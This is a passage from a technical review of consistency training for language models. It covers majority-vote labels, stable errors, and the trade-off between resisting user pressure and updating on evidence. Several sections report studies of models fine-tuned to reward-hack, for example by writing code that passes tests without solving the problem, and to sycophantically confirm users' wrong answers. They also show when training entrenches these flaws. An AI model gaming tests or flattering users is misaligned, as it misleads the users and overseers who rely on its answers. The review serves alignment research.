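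*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proved that agreement can correct errors in classifiers under certain conditions. An existing classifier gives each unlabelled example a *pseudolabel*, its best guess, which may be wrong. A new classifier then learns to match the pseudolabels while giving neighbouring examples the same label. Two examples are neighbours if small alterations can make them nearly identical.

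The main condition is called *expansion*. Let V be a set of examples that belong to one true class i, and let N(V) be the set of all their neighbours, including V itself. The class has (a, c)-expansion, with c greater than 1, if every V with a probability of at most a satisfies

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c · Pᵢ(V), 1}.

Suppose that 10% of a class has wrong pseudolabels and c = 3. These examples and their neighbours make up at least 30% of the class, so neighbours with correct pseudolabels make up at least 20%. To label the whole group alike, the new classifier must contradict either the wrong pseudolabels or the correct ones. Contradicting the wrong ones gives a better overall fit because there are fewer of them, so training favours correcting the errors.

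The other condition, *separation*, is that neighbours rarely belong to different classes. The equivalent for framing is that paired prompts have the same right answer. Under these conditions, the new classifier can be more accurate than the one that supplied its labels.

The proofs concern classifiers with a fixed set of labels, but they help explain the two questions above. The two wrong answers about Australia have three correct neighbours, so agreement favours Canberra. The three wrong answers about planets have only two correct neighbours, so agreement favours Mercury. If a model is wrong in every version of a question, reframing provides no correct neighbours. BCT doesn't choose the majority answer, so correct answers to the framed prompts can't override a wrong answer to the clean prompt.

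### Majority votes in reinforcement learning

Most research on majority targets takes the vote over repeated answers to one prompt rather than over framings. For example, a model may solve a maths problem 16 times and receive a reward for each solution that reaches the most common answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, if a wrong answer wins the vote, training makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by more. Wrong majorities become much more frequent as questions get harder. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), such training can improve a model at first and then make it collapse as it learns to exploit its own labels.

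However, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that wrong votes often do little harm. They studied five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems. For the same responses, they compared how training would change the model's parameters with majority labels and with verified answers. After they corrected for noise from the limited number of problems, the two changes pointed in the same direction.

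This happens because each training step combines many problems. A problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest came from the other problems. In one batch, the combined update made right answers more likely on 82% of the 76 problems whose majority answer was wrong.

Wilson and colleagues derived when the errors cancel out. As the number of problems in a batch grows, the misleading part of the update, relative to the correct update, approaches

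ε · (s_e / s_g) · √(ρ_e / ρ_g).

Here ε is the share of wrong labels, and s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the error and the correct update from a single problem. ρ_e measures how much the errors point in a common direction across problems, and ρ_g measures the same for the correct updates. If the errors have no common direction, ρ_e is zero and they cancel out, however many labels are wrong. Reversing 30% of the rewards at random left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share by a rule that targeted long correct responses and short wrong ones destroyed it.

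Errors caused by framing are more likely to lean in the same direction, because a tendency to agree with the user affects many questions in the same way. Widespread misconceptions may do so too. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail when errors are shared like this, or when repeated training on the same prompts makes errors accumulate. Even on maths problems, the model trained on verified answers ended with more accurate majority votes than the one trained on majority labels.

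### How common stable errors are

Taking the majority answer can't correct an error that a model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on trivia and science questions. They took a model's most likely answer and 15 random samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

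Self-consistent errors are also hard to detect. One common method measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning and treats high variation as a warning sign. Tan and colleagues measured how often this method ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, with 0.5 being the score for guessing. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

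More recent models have the same problem. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, mostly from professional exams. They varied each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options, with three variants of each kind. They scored how consistent the answers were from 0 to 1. The table divides the 23,170 results at a consistency of 0.8.

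| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Consistency below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Consistent answers were much more likely to be right. But most answers were consistent, so this group contained 60% of all errors. In 77.7% of the consistent errors, or nearly half of all errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

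A different model can catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. But Zhang and colleagues found that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 highly consistent errors, whereas independent failures would have produced only about 45 shared errors of any kind. A second model is therefore a useful check, but its agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right.

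### Consistency training on deliberately flawed models

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested what consistency training does to models that already behave badly. They created 108 flawed models by fine-tuning seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each had one of four flaws:

- *Reward hacking* means exploiting weaknesses in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.
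- *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that develops after training on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case risky financial advice.
- *Spurious correlation* means relying on a misleading cue. These models learned to rate a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned "ambiance".
- *Sycophancy* here means confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

The sycophantic models learned from about 20 examples in which a user proposed the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. Most then confirmed wrong answers too. On average, they did so 78% of the time.

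Africa and Mani then trained the flawed models with seven consistency methods, in 602 runs. Five of the methods generate a target answer for each prompt and fine-tune the model on it. The other two are BCT and ACT. As a control, they fine-tuned models on the models' own most likely responses without any selection. The table shows the average change in how often each flaw appeared, in percentage points, for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

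| Method | How it sets the target | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Most probable of three responses | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | A ranking model picks from three responses | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | Response that agrees with one in another format | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
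| Self-refinement | Model improves its own draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | Response with the model's own score attached | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | Output on the clean prompt | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | Activations on the clean prompt | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| Control | Most likely response, with no selection | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Reward hacking fell sharply with BCT and ACT, in 39 of 40 runs. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs with ACT and 7 of 20 with BCT. The BCT result could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear, since sycophancy fell in just 43 of 174 runs across all seven methods. Multi-view consistency is especially relevant to framing because it keeps an answer only if the model also gives it in another format, but it increased sycophancy on average.

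#### Does selecting consistent answers cause the harm?

Some methods generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani proved that this selection makes a flaw more common if higher-scoring responses are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to. In the first case, comparing more responses makes the flaw more common still.

For example, suppose half of a model's responses score high, and 60% of those are flawed, compared with 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random response is flawed 50% of the time. The better-scoring of two responses scores high 75% of the time, so it is flawed with probability 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. With four responses, the probability is about 0.59.

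In most of the experiments, however, η varied by less than 10 percentage points between low and high scores. For one model with reward hacking, training on a single response worked about as well as selecting from up to 16. Selection therefore explains little of the fall in reward hacking. Africa and Mani think the fall came mainly from training on the model's own outputs, which differ in style and content from the data that caused the flaw.

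Sycophancy seems to be different, because it rose with most of the selection methods but not in the control. It is unclear why selection would have this effect, since the scores were only weakly related to sycophancy too. The evidence is also limited, because only multi-view consistency was significantly worse than the control in direct comparisons, and some of the other methods sampled responses at random while the control did not.

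Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable behaviour and weakens unstable behaviour. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of confirmation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. The KL divergence between the responses of an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But which behaviour is stable may change with scale. In ten runs on 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose by an average of 23 points.

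#### Why other studies found the opposite

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT made models less sycophantic. Africa and Mani attribute the difference in results to the models used at the start. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, which usually answer clean prompts well. The flawed models were already sycophantic, so their target answers were often sycophantic too.

Results from two types of Llama 3.1 model support the idea that the starting point matters. *Base* models have only learned to predict text, while *instruction-tuned* models are trained further to be helpful assistants. With the five methods that generate targets, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base models but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned ones. Africa and Mani therefore recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for it again afterwards.

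Their explanation fits BCT and ACT less well. In their published example, the clean prompt contains only a request for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with no user's answer for the model to confirm. Damage from training may partly explain the results for these two methods. Models trained with BCT and ACT scored 26% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, while models trained with the other methods scored about 52%. A model that can no longer do the maths may agree with the user by default, and it may also be unable to exploit a scoring system. Their version of BCT also matched the probabilities of tokens that the two prompts share, whereas the original, by Chua and colleagues, trained on complete responses. The results show that consistency training can amplify a flaw, but the figures for BCT and ACT are weak evidence about well-tuned versions of those methods.

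### Collapse to a constant answer

If a consistency method has no fixed target, a model can satisfy it by giving the same answer to every question. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, saw this happen with MedGemma 4B, a medical model that answers questions about images. They wanted it to give the same answer to "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" (a collapsed lung) and "Does this show a pneumothorax?" At first they trained it only to minimize the KL divergence between its answers to the two wordings, averaged over both directions. It learned to answer "Yes" to every question about every X-ray, and its accuracy fell to chance.

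BCT is less prone to this because its targets are saved answers, which differ from question to question. A model that always output "Yes" would have a high loss whenever the saved answer was "No". In the medical model, both answers could change, so a constant "Yes" was not penalized. Wei, Shen and colleagues prevent the same problem in their analysis of learning without pseudolabels by requiring the classifier to use each label often enough.

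Sadanandan and Behzadan solved it by adding a term for accuracy. With p and p′ for the model's answer probabilities under the two wordings and y for the correct answer, the loss became

L = ½[D(p‖p′) + D(p′‖p)] + λ[−log p(y) − log p′(y)],

with λ = 1. If the correct answer is "No", a model that says "Yes" with probability 0.99 under both wordings still has a consistency loss of zero, but its accuracy term is about 9.2. Training used 500 pairs of questions with known answers.

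| | Before training | After training with both terms |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed with the wording | 14.6% | 4.4% |
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| Answers that changed, on a different set of X-rays | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| Accuracy on the different set | 66.4% | 69.4% |

Accuracy in the main test fell by three questions out of 158, which could easily be chance. The accuracy term therefore prevented the collapse and kept most of the gain in consistency.

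### Ways to avoid locking in errors

The most direct safeguard is to train only on targets that someone has verified. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this by removing claims that the model couldn't judge correctly without a user's opinion. In the example above, this filter would keep the question about planets and drop the one about Australia. The model would learn to resist framing on a question it can answer, and training would not directly reinforce its error about Sydney. When labels are missing, a tool can sometimes check an answer, for example by running code. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes giving verified answers more weight in the vote.

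Mixing in labelled data can correct errors as well as avoid them. In the MedGemma experiment, it also prevented collapse, and 500 pairs were enough for a narrow task. It is less clear how many labels a general chatbot would need, or whether correct labels on some topics would protect its answers on others.

Labels from a stronger model are cheaper than human ones, but they don't always help. When Africa and Mani replaced half of the generated targets for a reward-hacking model with responses from Llama 3.1 70B, training reduced reward hacking by only 2%, instead of 25%. When they replaced half with responses from the original 8-billion-parameter model, before it became flawed, training reduced reward hacking by 39%, instead of 20%. They suggest the larger model's responses were too unlike those of the model in training. This experiment tested one flaw in one small model, so it doesn't show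 that a stronger model is a poor source of facts.

Another option is to leave out questions on which the model is uncertain. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports that a majority answer's chance of being right falls almost in proportion as its share of the votes falls. *MILES* (2026) likewise reports that majority answers with high agreement are more accurate than majority answers overall. But this filter can't remove errors the model makes consistently. In the results of Zhang and colleagues, keeping only the consistent answers would still leave an error rate of 5.8%, down from 8.7%.

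If developers treat an answer as uncertain whenever framing changes it, and drop those questions, they remove the examples that training needs most. They can instead sample several answers to the clean prompt and keep the question if those answers agree, even if the framed prompt produces a different one. For the two questions above, this would filter out "Sydney" if the model's sampled answers varied, but not if the model gave "Sydney" consistently.

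Training towards a distribution of answers avoids turning a slight preference into a fixed answer. Suppose a model answers the clean prompt with "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40% of the time. Training towards the most common answer moves "Canberra" from 40% to zero, while training towards the whole distribution keeps it at 40%. On-policy and rate-matching consistency training both work roughly this way, although the studies that introduced them didn't test whether they prevent entrenchment. Training towards a distribution also preserves any flaw in it. Africa and Mani used a version of BCT with probabilities as targets, and sycophancy still rose on average.

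Combining several models may improve the target. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which three models learn from one another's answers, weighted by how the answers relate. The method did better than fine-tuning on majority answers in every comparison. However, the comparisons used reasoning tasks, and the models could still share an error.

### Questions without a right answer

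Verified labels and accuracy terms don't apply to questions of value, such as whether voting should be compulsory. Some of these questions rest partly on factual claims, such as claims about how compulsory voting affects turnout, which developers can check separately. The remaining value judgment has no correct answer against which developers can test the clean response or the majority answer.

When a model leans only weakly towards an answer, using that answer as the training target can turn the leaning into a firm position. If a model answers "yes" to the clean question 55% of the time, training it on that single answer would teach it to say "yes" under every framing. The majority answer across framings depends on which framings the developers chose, so adding more prompts that lean towards "no" could reverse it. Training the model to match its original distribution of answers would keep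 the 55–45 split, but that split comes from the model's earlier training, and there is no particular reason to treat it as correct. A user who asks once would still get one answer or the other by chance.

Pres, Li and colleagues suggest making the target depend on values the user has chosen. Users who state the same values should get answers that agree in substance, and no user should have another group's principles imposed on them. A user who asks for an answer based on individual liberty may get a different answer from one who prioritizes equal participation, but rewording either request should not change the substance of the answer. They add that the values should come from the user or with the user's consent, and that the model should not infer them from protected attributes such as race. This is a proposal without experiments, and it doesn't specify what a model should say to a user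 who has stated no values.

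## Keeping the model able to change its answer on evidence

The model should change its answer when a prompt contains a good enough reason, whichever answer developers choose to hold fixed. A user's disagreement may be such a reason, depending on how often the user is right and on the model's confidence in its answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, shows how much the disagreement should count.

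Suppose that a question has two possible answers. The model gives its own answer a probability p, and a user who is right a share r of the time prefers the other one. If the user's mistakes are independent of the model's, then

new odds = old odds × (1 − r)/r,

where the odds are p/(1 − p). When the user is right 70% of the time, disagreement multiplies the odds by 3/7. A model with a confidence of 0.80 starts with odds of 4. These fall to about 1.7, which is a confidence of 0.63, so the model should keep its answer but be less sure of it. A model with a confidence of 0.60 should drop to 0.39 and switch to the user's answer. With two options, the model should switch whenever r is greater than p.

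By this standard, a model should ignore disagreement completely only if the user does no better than a coin toss. Even "Are you sure?" can be slight evidence that an answer is wrong. If users ask it twice as often after wrong answers as after right ones, the question halves the odds that the answer is right, so a confidence of 0.80 should fall to 0.67.

Ignoring users' suggestions can raise or lower a model's accuracy, depending on how often the suggestions are right. Suppose a model that listens to users answers 92% of questions correctly when they suggest the right answer, but only 50% when they suggest a wrong one. After training for full invariance, it ignores their suggestions and scores 80% in both cases.

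| Share of suggestions that are right | Accuracy if the model listens | Accuracy if it ignores users |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 50% | 71% | 80% |
| 71% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 88% | 80% |

Ignoring users is better when they are right less than about 71% of the time (0.92r + 0.50(1 − r) < 0.80, where r is how often they are right). A test where the user is always wrong measures only the top row of the table, where ignoring users looks best. A model that could tell good suggestions from bad ones would do better than either approach.

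### Measuring yielding and updating separately

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma and colleagues measured what training against sycophancy does to both kinds of change. The model first answers a question on its own. If its answer is right, the user proposes a wrong one and asks, "Are you sure?" If its answer is wrong, it receives a note with evidence for the right one. This gives two rates:

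- *Unsupported yielding* is the share of right first answers that the model abandons under pressure.
- *Warranted updating*, which they call rational updating, is the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects after seeing the evidence.

They measured updating once with the evidence presented as a reference note and once with the same text presented as the user's own view.

The four models had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (little-known facts), EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false) and AQuA (algebra problems). Before training, average yielding ranged from 17% in Qwen3 8B to 74% in Llama 3.2 3B. The models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers when given a reference note. That share was 7 to 15 percentage points lower when the user presented the same text as a personal view.

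Ma and colleagues then trained each model with DPO. In "anti-pressure" training, the preferred reply kept a correct answer when the user pushed back. Joint training added examples in which the preferred reply corrected a wrong answer in response to evidence. The table shows the changes in Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. Ideally, yielding should fall and both measures of updating should rise.

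| Dataset | Training | Yielding | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EX-FEVER | Anti-pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| PopQA | Anti-pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Anti-pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Joint | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
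| AQuA | Anti-pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| AQuA | Joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

On EX-FEVER, anti-pressure training lowered the rate of updating more than the rate of yielding. Similar training improved both on PopQA, possibly because a PopQA note often states the answer outright, whereas on EX-FEVER and AQuA the model has to work out what the evidence implies for a claim or a calculation.

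Anti-pressure training reduced yielding on all four datasets in the two Llama models and in Gemma 3 4B. In 9 of these 12 model-dataset pairs, at least one measure of updating got worse, though sometimes only by a few points. Qwen3 8B, which rarely yielded before training, yielded more often on every dataset afterward.

Joint training improved all three measures in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and had mixed results in the other 7. Adding examples of good updating therefore helps, but not reliably. Every note in the test supported the right answer, so even a model that adopted whatever answer a note supported would get a perfect score for updating.

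### How much weight models give to different sources

Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy is a failure of the generally useful ability to update on information in the prompt. They tested two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They added to each question a sentence endorsing a wrong option, and varied who endorsed it.

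The models followed experts, reference works and search tools more often than they followed the user, and they followed the user more often than an unnamed friend. They also followed a source more often when told it was right 90% of the time than when told it was right 50% or 20% of the time. In another test, the user and an outside source, such as a professor, backed different wrong options. Models that changed their answer sided with the outside source more often than with the user.

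A desire for the user's approval doesn't explain these results well. In some prompts, Shapira and colleagues told the model that only a private grader, not the user, would see its answer. The user's opinion still changed the answer about as much as when the user could see it.

The models respond to the apparent strength of evidence, as Bayes' rule requires, but those that respond less to users also respond less to everyone else. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted a suggestion that conflicted with their own answer. The suggestion was right in half of the cases, and the model's answer was right in the other half.

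| Source of the suggestion | Claude Opus 5 adopted it | Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| User | 21% | 78% |
| Source described as reliable | 27% | 98% |

Opus adopted only 27% of suggestions from reliable sources, some of which should have changed its answer. That was just 6 points above its rate for suggestions from users, compared with a 20-point gap for Sonnet, so Opus distinguished less between reliable sources and users. A test of sycophancy alone would still rank Opus far above Sonnet.

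Simple remedies had the same side effect. Shapira and colleagues instructed models not to agree too readily with the user, without mentioning other sources. The models then followed users less but also followed reliable sources less, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 in the GPT and Claude models).

Models can also react too little to evidence. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) compared models with people on Metaculus, a website where users forecast future events. They collected 1,613 pairs, each with a yes/no question and a news item that appeared while the question was open. They asked a model for a probability before and after it saw the news, then compared the change with how much the website's combined forecast moved.

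The six models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, generally changed their forecasts too little. Their stated probabilities moved in the same direction as people's (up, down or no change) in only 22% to 35% of cases. When Yuan and colleagues asked only which way the news should move the forecast, the best model agreed with people 49% of the time. Neither showing the models all the earlier news nor showing them the human forecast helped.

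These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. The models had to give a whole number from 1 to 10, so they could not match small movements in the human forecast. An automatic search chose the news, so it may not have been the news that changed people's minds. The models are also small and old by current standards. Still, if a model gives too much weight to opinions and too little to news, training it to react less to everything will fix its overreaction to opinions but make it respond even less to news.

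### Do yielding and updating use the same parts of a model?

The two behaviours may change together because they depend on the same parameters, also called weights. Shapira and colleagues tested this by removing weights from two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss ℓ on a response:

predicted change in loss ≈ −w · ∂ℓ/∂w.

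They averaged each weight's score over 512 responses in which the model had given in to a user who offered no evidence. A high average means removing the weight should make such responses less likely. They excluded the weights that mattered most for 512 ordinary responses, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights (about one in ten million) to zero.

The table shows the effects, with shifts measured in log-odds. A shift of 1 multiplies the odds of the asserted answer by about 2.7.

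| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned under user influence | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Shift when a user asserts the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Shift when a reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Shift when a reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
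| Accuracy on MMLU | 57.0% | 57.7% | 67.9% | 64.3% |

Removing the weights made both models less sycophantic but also less responsive to correct information from reliable sources. As a control, Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of each model, and sycophancy hardly changed. The pruned models could still learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not lost the general ability to use context.

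By the standard of Bayes' rule, Llama was overreacting before pruning. If a source is right 90% of the time on four-option questions and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options, its assertion should multiply the odds of the answer it gives by 27. The reliable source's assertion shifted Llama's log-odds by 6.14, which multiplies the odds by about 460, and the user's unsupported assertion multiplied them by about 370. After pruning, the factors were about 17 for the source and 19 for the user. Llama hardly distinguished between users and reliable sources when they asserted the right answer, and pruning reduced its response to both without making it better at telling them apart.

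Shapira and colleagues then repeated the weight selection using only examples in which the model followed a reliable source and the prompt contained no user opinion. They counted how many of the resulting 1,000 weights they had also selected for sycophancy.

| Selection compared with the sycophancy weights | Overlap in Llama | Overlap in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy again, with different examples | 84.7% | 69.9% |
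| Following reliable sources | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| Following reliable sources that are wrong | 37.5% | 28.2% |
| Recalling facts, with no claim in the prompt | 1.0% | 0.7% |

Sycophancy and following reliable sources overlap far more than a general role in answering factual questions can explain, but much less than two selections for sycophancy overlap with each other. The two behaviours therefore share some of their mechanisms, and it may be possible to change one without changing the other.

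Ma and colleagues also found that responding to pressure and responding to evidence share parts of the model. Of the 50 MLP neurons with the most influence on each behaviour, 38% to 90% were the same, depending on the model and dataset, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance. They also calculated a direction for each behaviour, which is the average change in the model's activations when it receives pressure or evidence. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.40 to 0.84, where 1 means identical.

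The similarity of the directions is weaker evidence than it seems. Both directions come from comparing a conversation that has a second message with one that has none, so they share whatever effect any second message would have. Lee (2026) found another problem in *Room to Reconsider*. The similarity between the direction for abandoning right answers and the one for correcting wrong answers was 0.785, but Lee still got 0.6 to 0.9 after randomly shuffling the labels, which should have removed any real relationship, and withdrew the result.

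### Does invariance training have the same cost?

None of these experiments tests BCT or OPCT. Ma and colleagues trained models on preferred replies to pushback and steered their activations. Shapira and colleagues changed the prompts, steered activations and removed weights. We can therefore only infer that training a model to give the same answer to clean and framed prompts would also make it less responsive to evidence.

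The training objectives give some reason to expect this. In OPCT, a teacher that is given only the clean prompt scores the student's response to the framed one. Suppose the added text in a training pair is real evidence. The teacher's prompt is "My basil is wilting. Does it need more water?", and the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. The student's prompt adds that the soil is soaking wet, and the student gives "no" a probability of 0.9. The training signal for "no" is δ = log(0.9/0.3) ≈ 1.1, so training makes the right answer less probable. BCT would train the student to answer "yes" if that was the saved answer. Developers would try to leave out such pairs when separating framing from evidence, but neither objective rewards the model for using good information.

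In the closest direct test, Gupta and colleagues found that BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. When they pooled all positions of the suggestion in the prompt, the influence of correct suggestions fell 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as that of wrong ones in seven of the eight combinations of model and method. The ratio was 3.55 in the eighth, BCT on Llama, because training barely reduced the influence of wrong suggestions.

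The training data partly explains this. Only 239 of the 1,213 training questions came with a correct suggestion. Even on those, the clean answer that BCT used as its target disagreed with the suggestion in 144 cases for Gemma and 114 for Llama. In those cases, BCT trained the model to reject a correct suggestion in favour of its own mistake.

Gupta and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tang and Khanna (2026), who trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on a target equivalent to BCT's. The trained models agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer.

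These results show that invariance training can make models reject correct opinions, but an opinion without reasons is only slight evidence. They don't show what happens when the user supplies a document, a measurement or a sound argument. A model might learn to discount phrases such as "I think the answer is B" and still read a document carefully. The OPCT results don't even show whether the model still accepts correct suggestions, because Han and colleagues used only incorrect ones in their sycophancy data. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model with BCT and another with OPCT, then give both real evidence against their wrong answers.

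### Training models to both resist and accept

The most obvious remedy is to include training pairs in which the answer should change. One prompt contains only the question, the other adds real evidence, and each has its own target answer. Ma and colleagues follow this idea in their joint training, with the mixed results described above.

It seems to matter whether the prompt contains evidence. Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT more selective by letting its targets depend on whether the suggestion was correct, but in most cases this only weakened the training's effect. When a user says "I believe the answer is B" and gives no reason, nothing in the prompt shows whether B is right, so a model can learn to accept correct suggestions and reject the others only if it already has some idea of the answer. Evidence such as a wet pot of soil gives the model another basis for judging the suggestion.

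Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on arguments instead. Their method, persuasion-balanced training, has four steps:

1. Two small models discuss a trivia question for up to four turns. At each turn, a model writes several alternative replies, for example one that argues from logic, one that appeals to emotion and one that gives in.
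2. The alternatives form a tree, and each reply y gets the score s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′). Here correct(y) is 1 if the reply contains the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum covers the replies y′ that directly follow it.
3. When two alternatives at the same point give different answers, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred reply and the other becomes the rejected one.
4. The researchers balance the pairs that reward resistance with those that reward acceptance, fine-tune a model on the preferred replies and then apply DPO.

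A reply can score higher if it leads to the right answer later. For example, simply saying "I disagree" may prompt the other model to reconsider.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested models on new dialogues. In half of them, the model had given a right answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the model was wrong and the other speaker was right. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B ended with the right answer.

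| Training | Right answer under attack | Wrong answer that needs correcting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist removed most of its ability to accept corrections. It also didn't improve resistance, perhaps because some training runs taught the model to refuse to answer. In the two smaller models, resist-only training at least doubled resistance but cut acceptance by about two thirds. Balanced training improved both resistance and acceptance in Llama 3.1 8B. In Mistral 7B, it raised resistance from 25% to 53% but lowered acceptance from 66% to 59%.

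The balanced models also stayed more accurate when a user challenged an answer without giving evidence. When the user said, "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the original 70B model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%. After balanced training, its accuracy stayed at 73%. On datasets not used in training, balanced training also reduced how often the model adopted a persuasive opponent's misinformation, from 61% to 23%.

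Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy when an 8-billion-parameter model with balanced training would change its answer, using the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the proposed one. How confident the speakers sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to choose the answer it rated more plausible.

This works well for trivia, where a model can often recognize a right answer that it failed to produce. It may work less well for information that is new to the model or contradicts what it learned. When a user reports a surprising but true fact, the model needs to weigh the source and the argument, and the dialogues contained no outside evidence that would teach it to do that.

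Later results are mixed. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a method that trains the model's reasoning. The trained models accepted 65% (Mistral), 72% (Llama 2) and 80% (Qwen) of users' tentative but correct suggestions. The Mistral and Qwen rates were the highest of any method compared. Joint training by Ma and colleagues was less successful than the persuasion-balanced training of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues balanced their pairs and tested on the kind of dialogue they had trained on. Ma and colleagues combined all their examples, which for Llama 3.1 meant 336 on resisting pressure and 875 on using evidence.

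### Training on Bayesian updates

Preferred and rejected replies teach a model whether to change its answer, but not how far to move its confidence. Developers could instead calculate the right probability for each prompt and use it as the target. With q(y) as the target probability of answer y, the loss would be

L = −Σ_y q(y) log π(y | prompt).

If a user who is right 70% of the time disagrees with a model that gives its own answer a probability of 0.80, the training targets would be 0.63 for the model's answer and 0.37 for the user's. Invariance training would keep the targets at 0.80 and 0.20. Developers could vary the source's stated reliability so that the model has to take that reliability into account. A source that is right half the time would not change the targets.

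This method needs good starting probabilities. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95, disagreement from one such user should lower it only to 0.89. It would fall below one half only after four such users disagreed independently, which would lower it to 0.39. Bayesian training would therefore preserve a confident error for a while, but evidence against it could still accumulate. Invariance training would keep the answer at 0.95 however many users disagreed.

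Real prompts also rarely state how reliable a source is, so Shapira and colleagues treat Bayes' rule as a standard for judging whether an update is warranted, without assuming that models follow it. They cite work by Qiu and colleagues, *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, on training models to reason this way. None of the experiments by Shapira, Ma, Gupta or Stengel-Eskin and their colleagues involve such training, so it is unclear how well it would protect a model against unsupported opinions.

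### Separating the two directions inside the model

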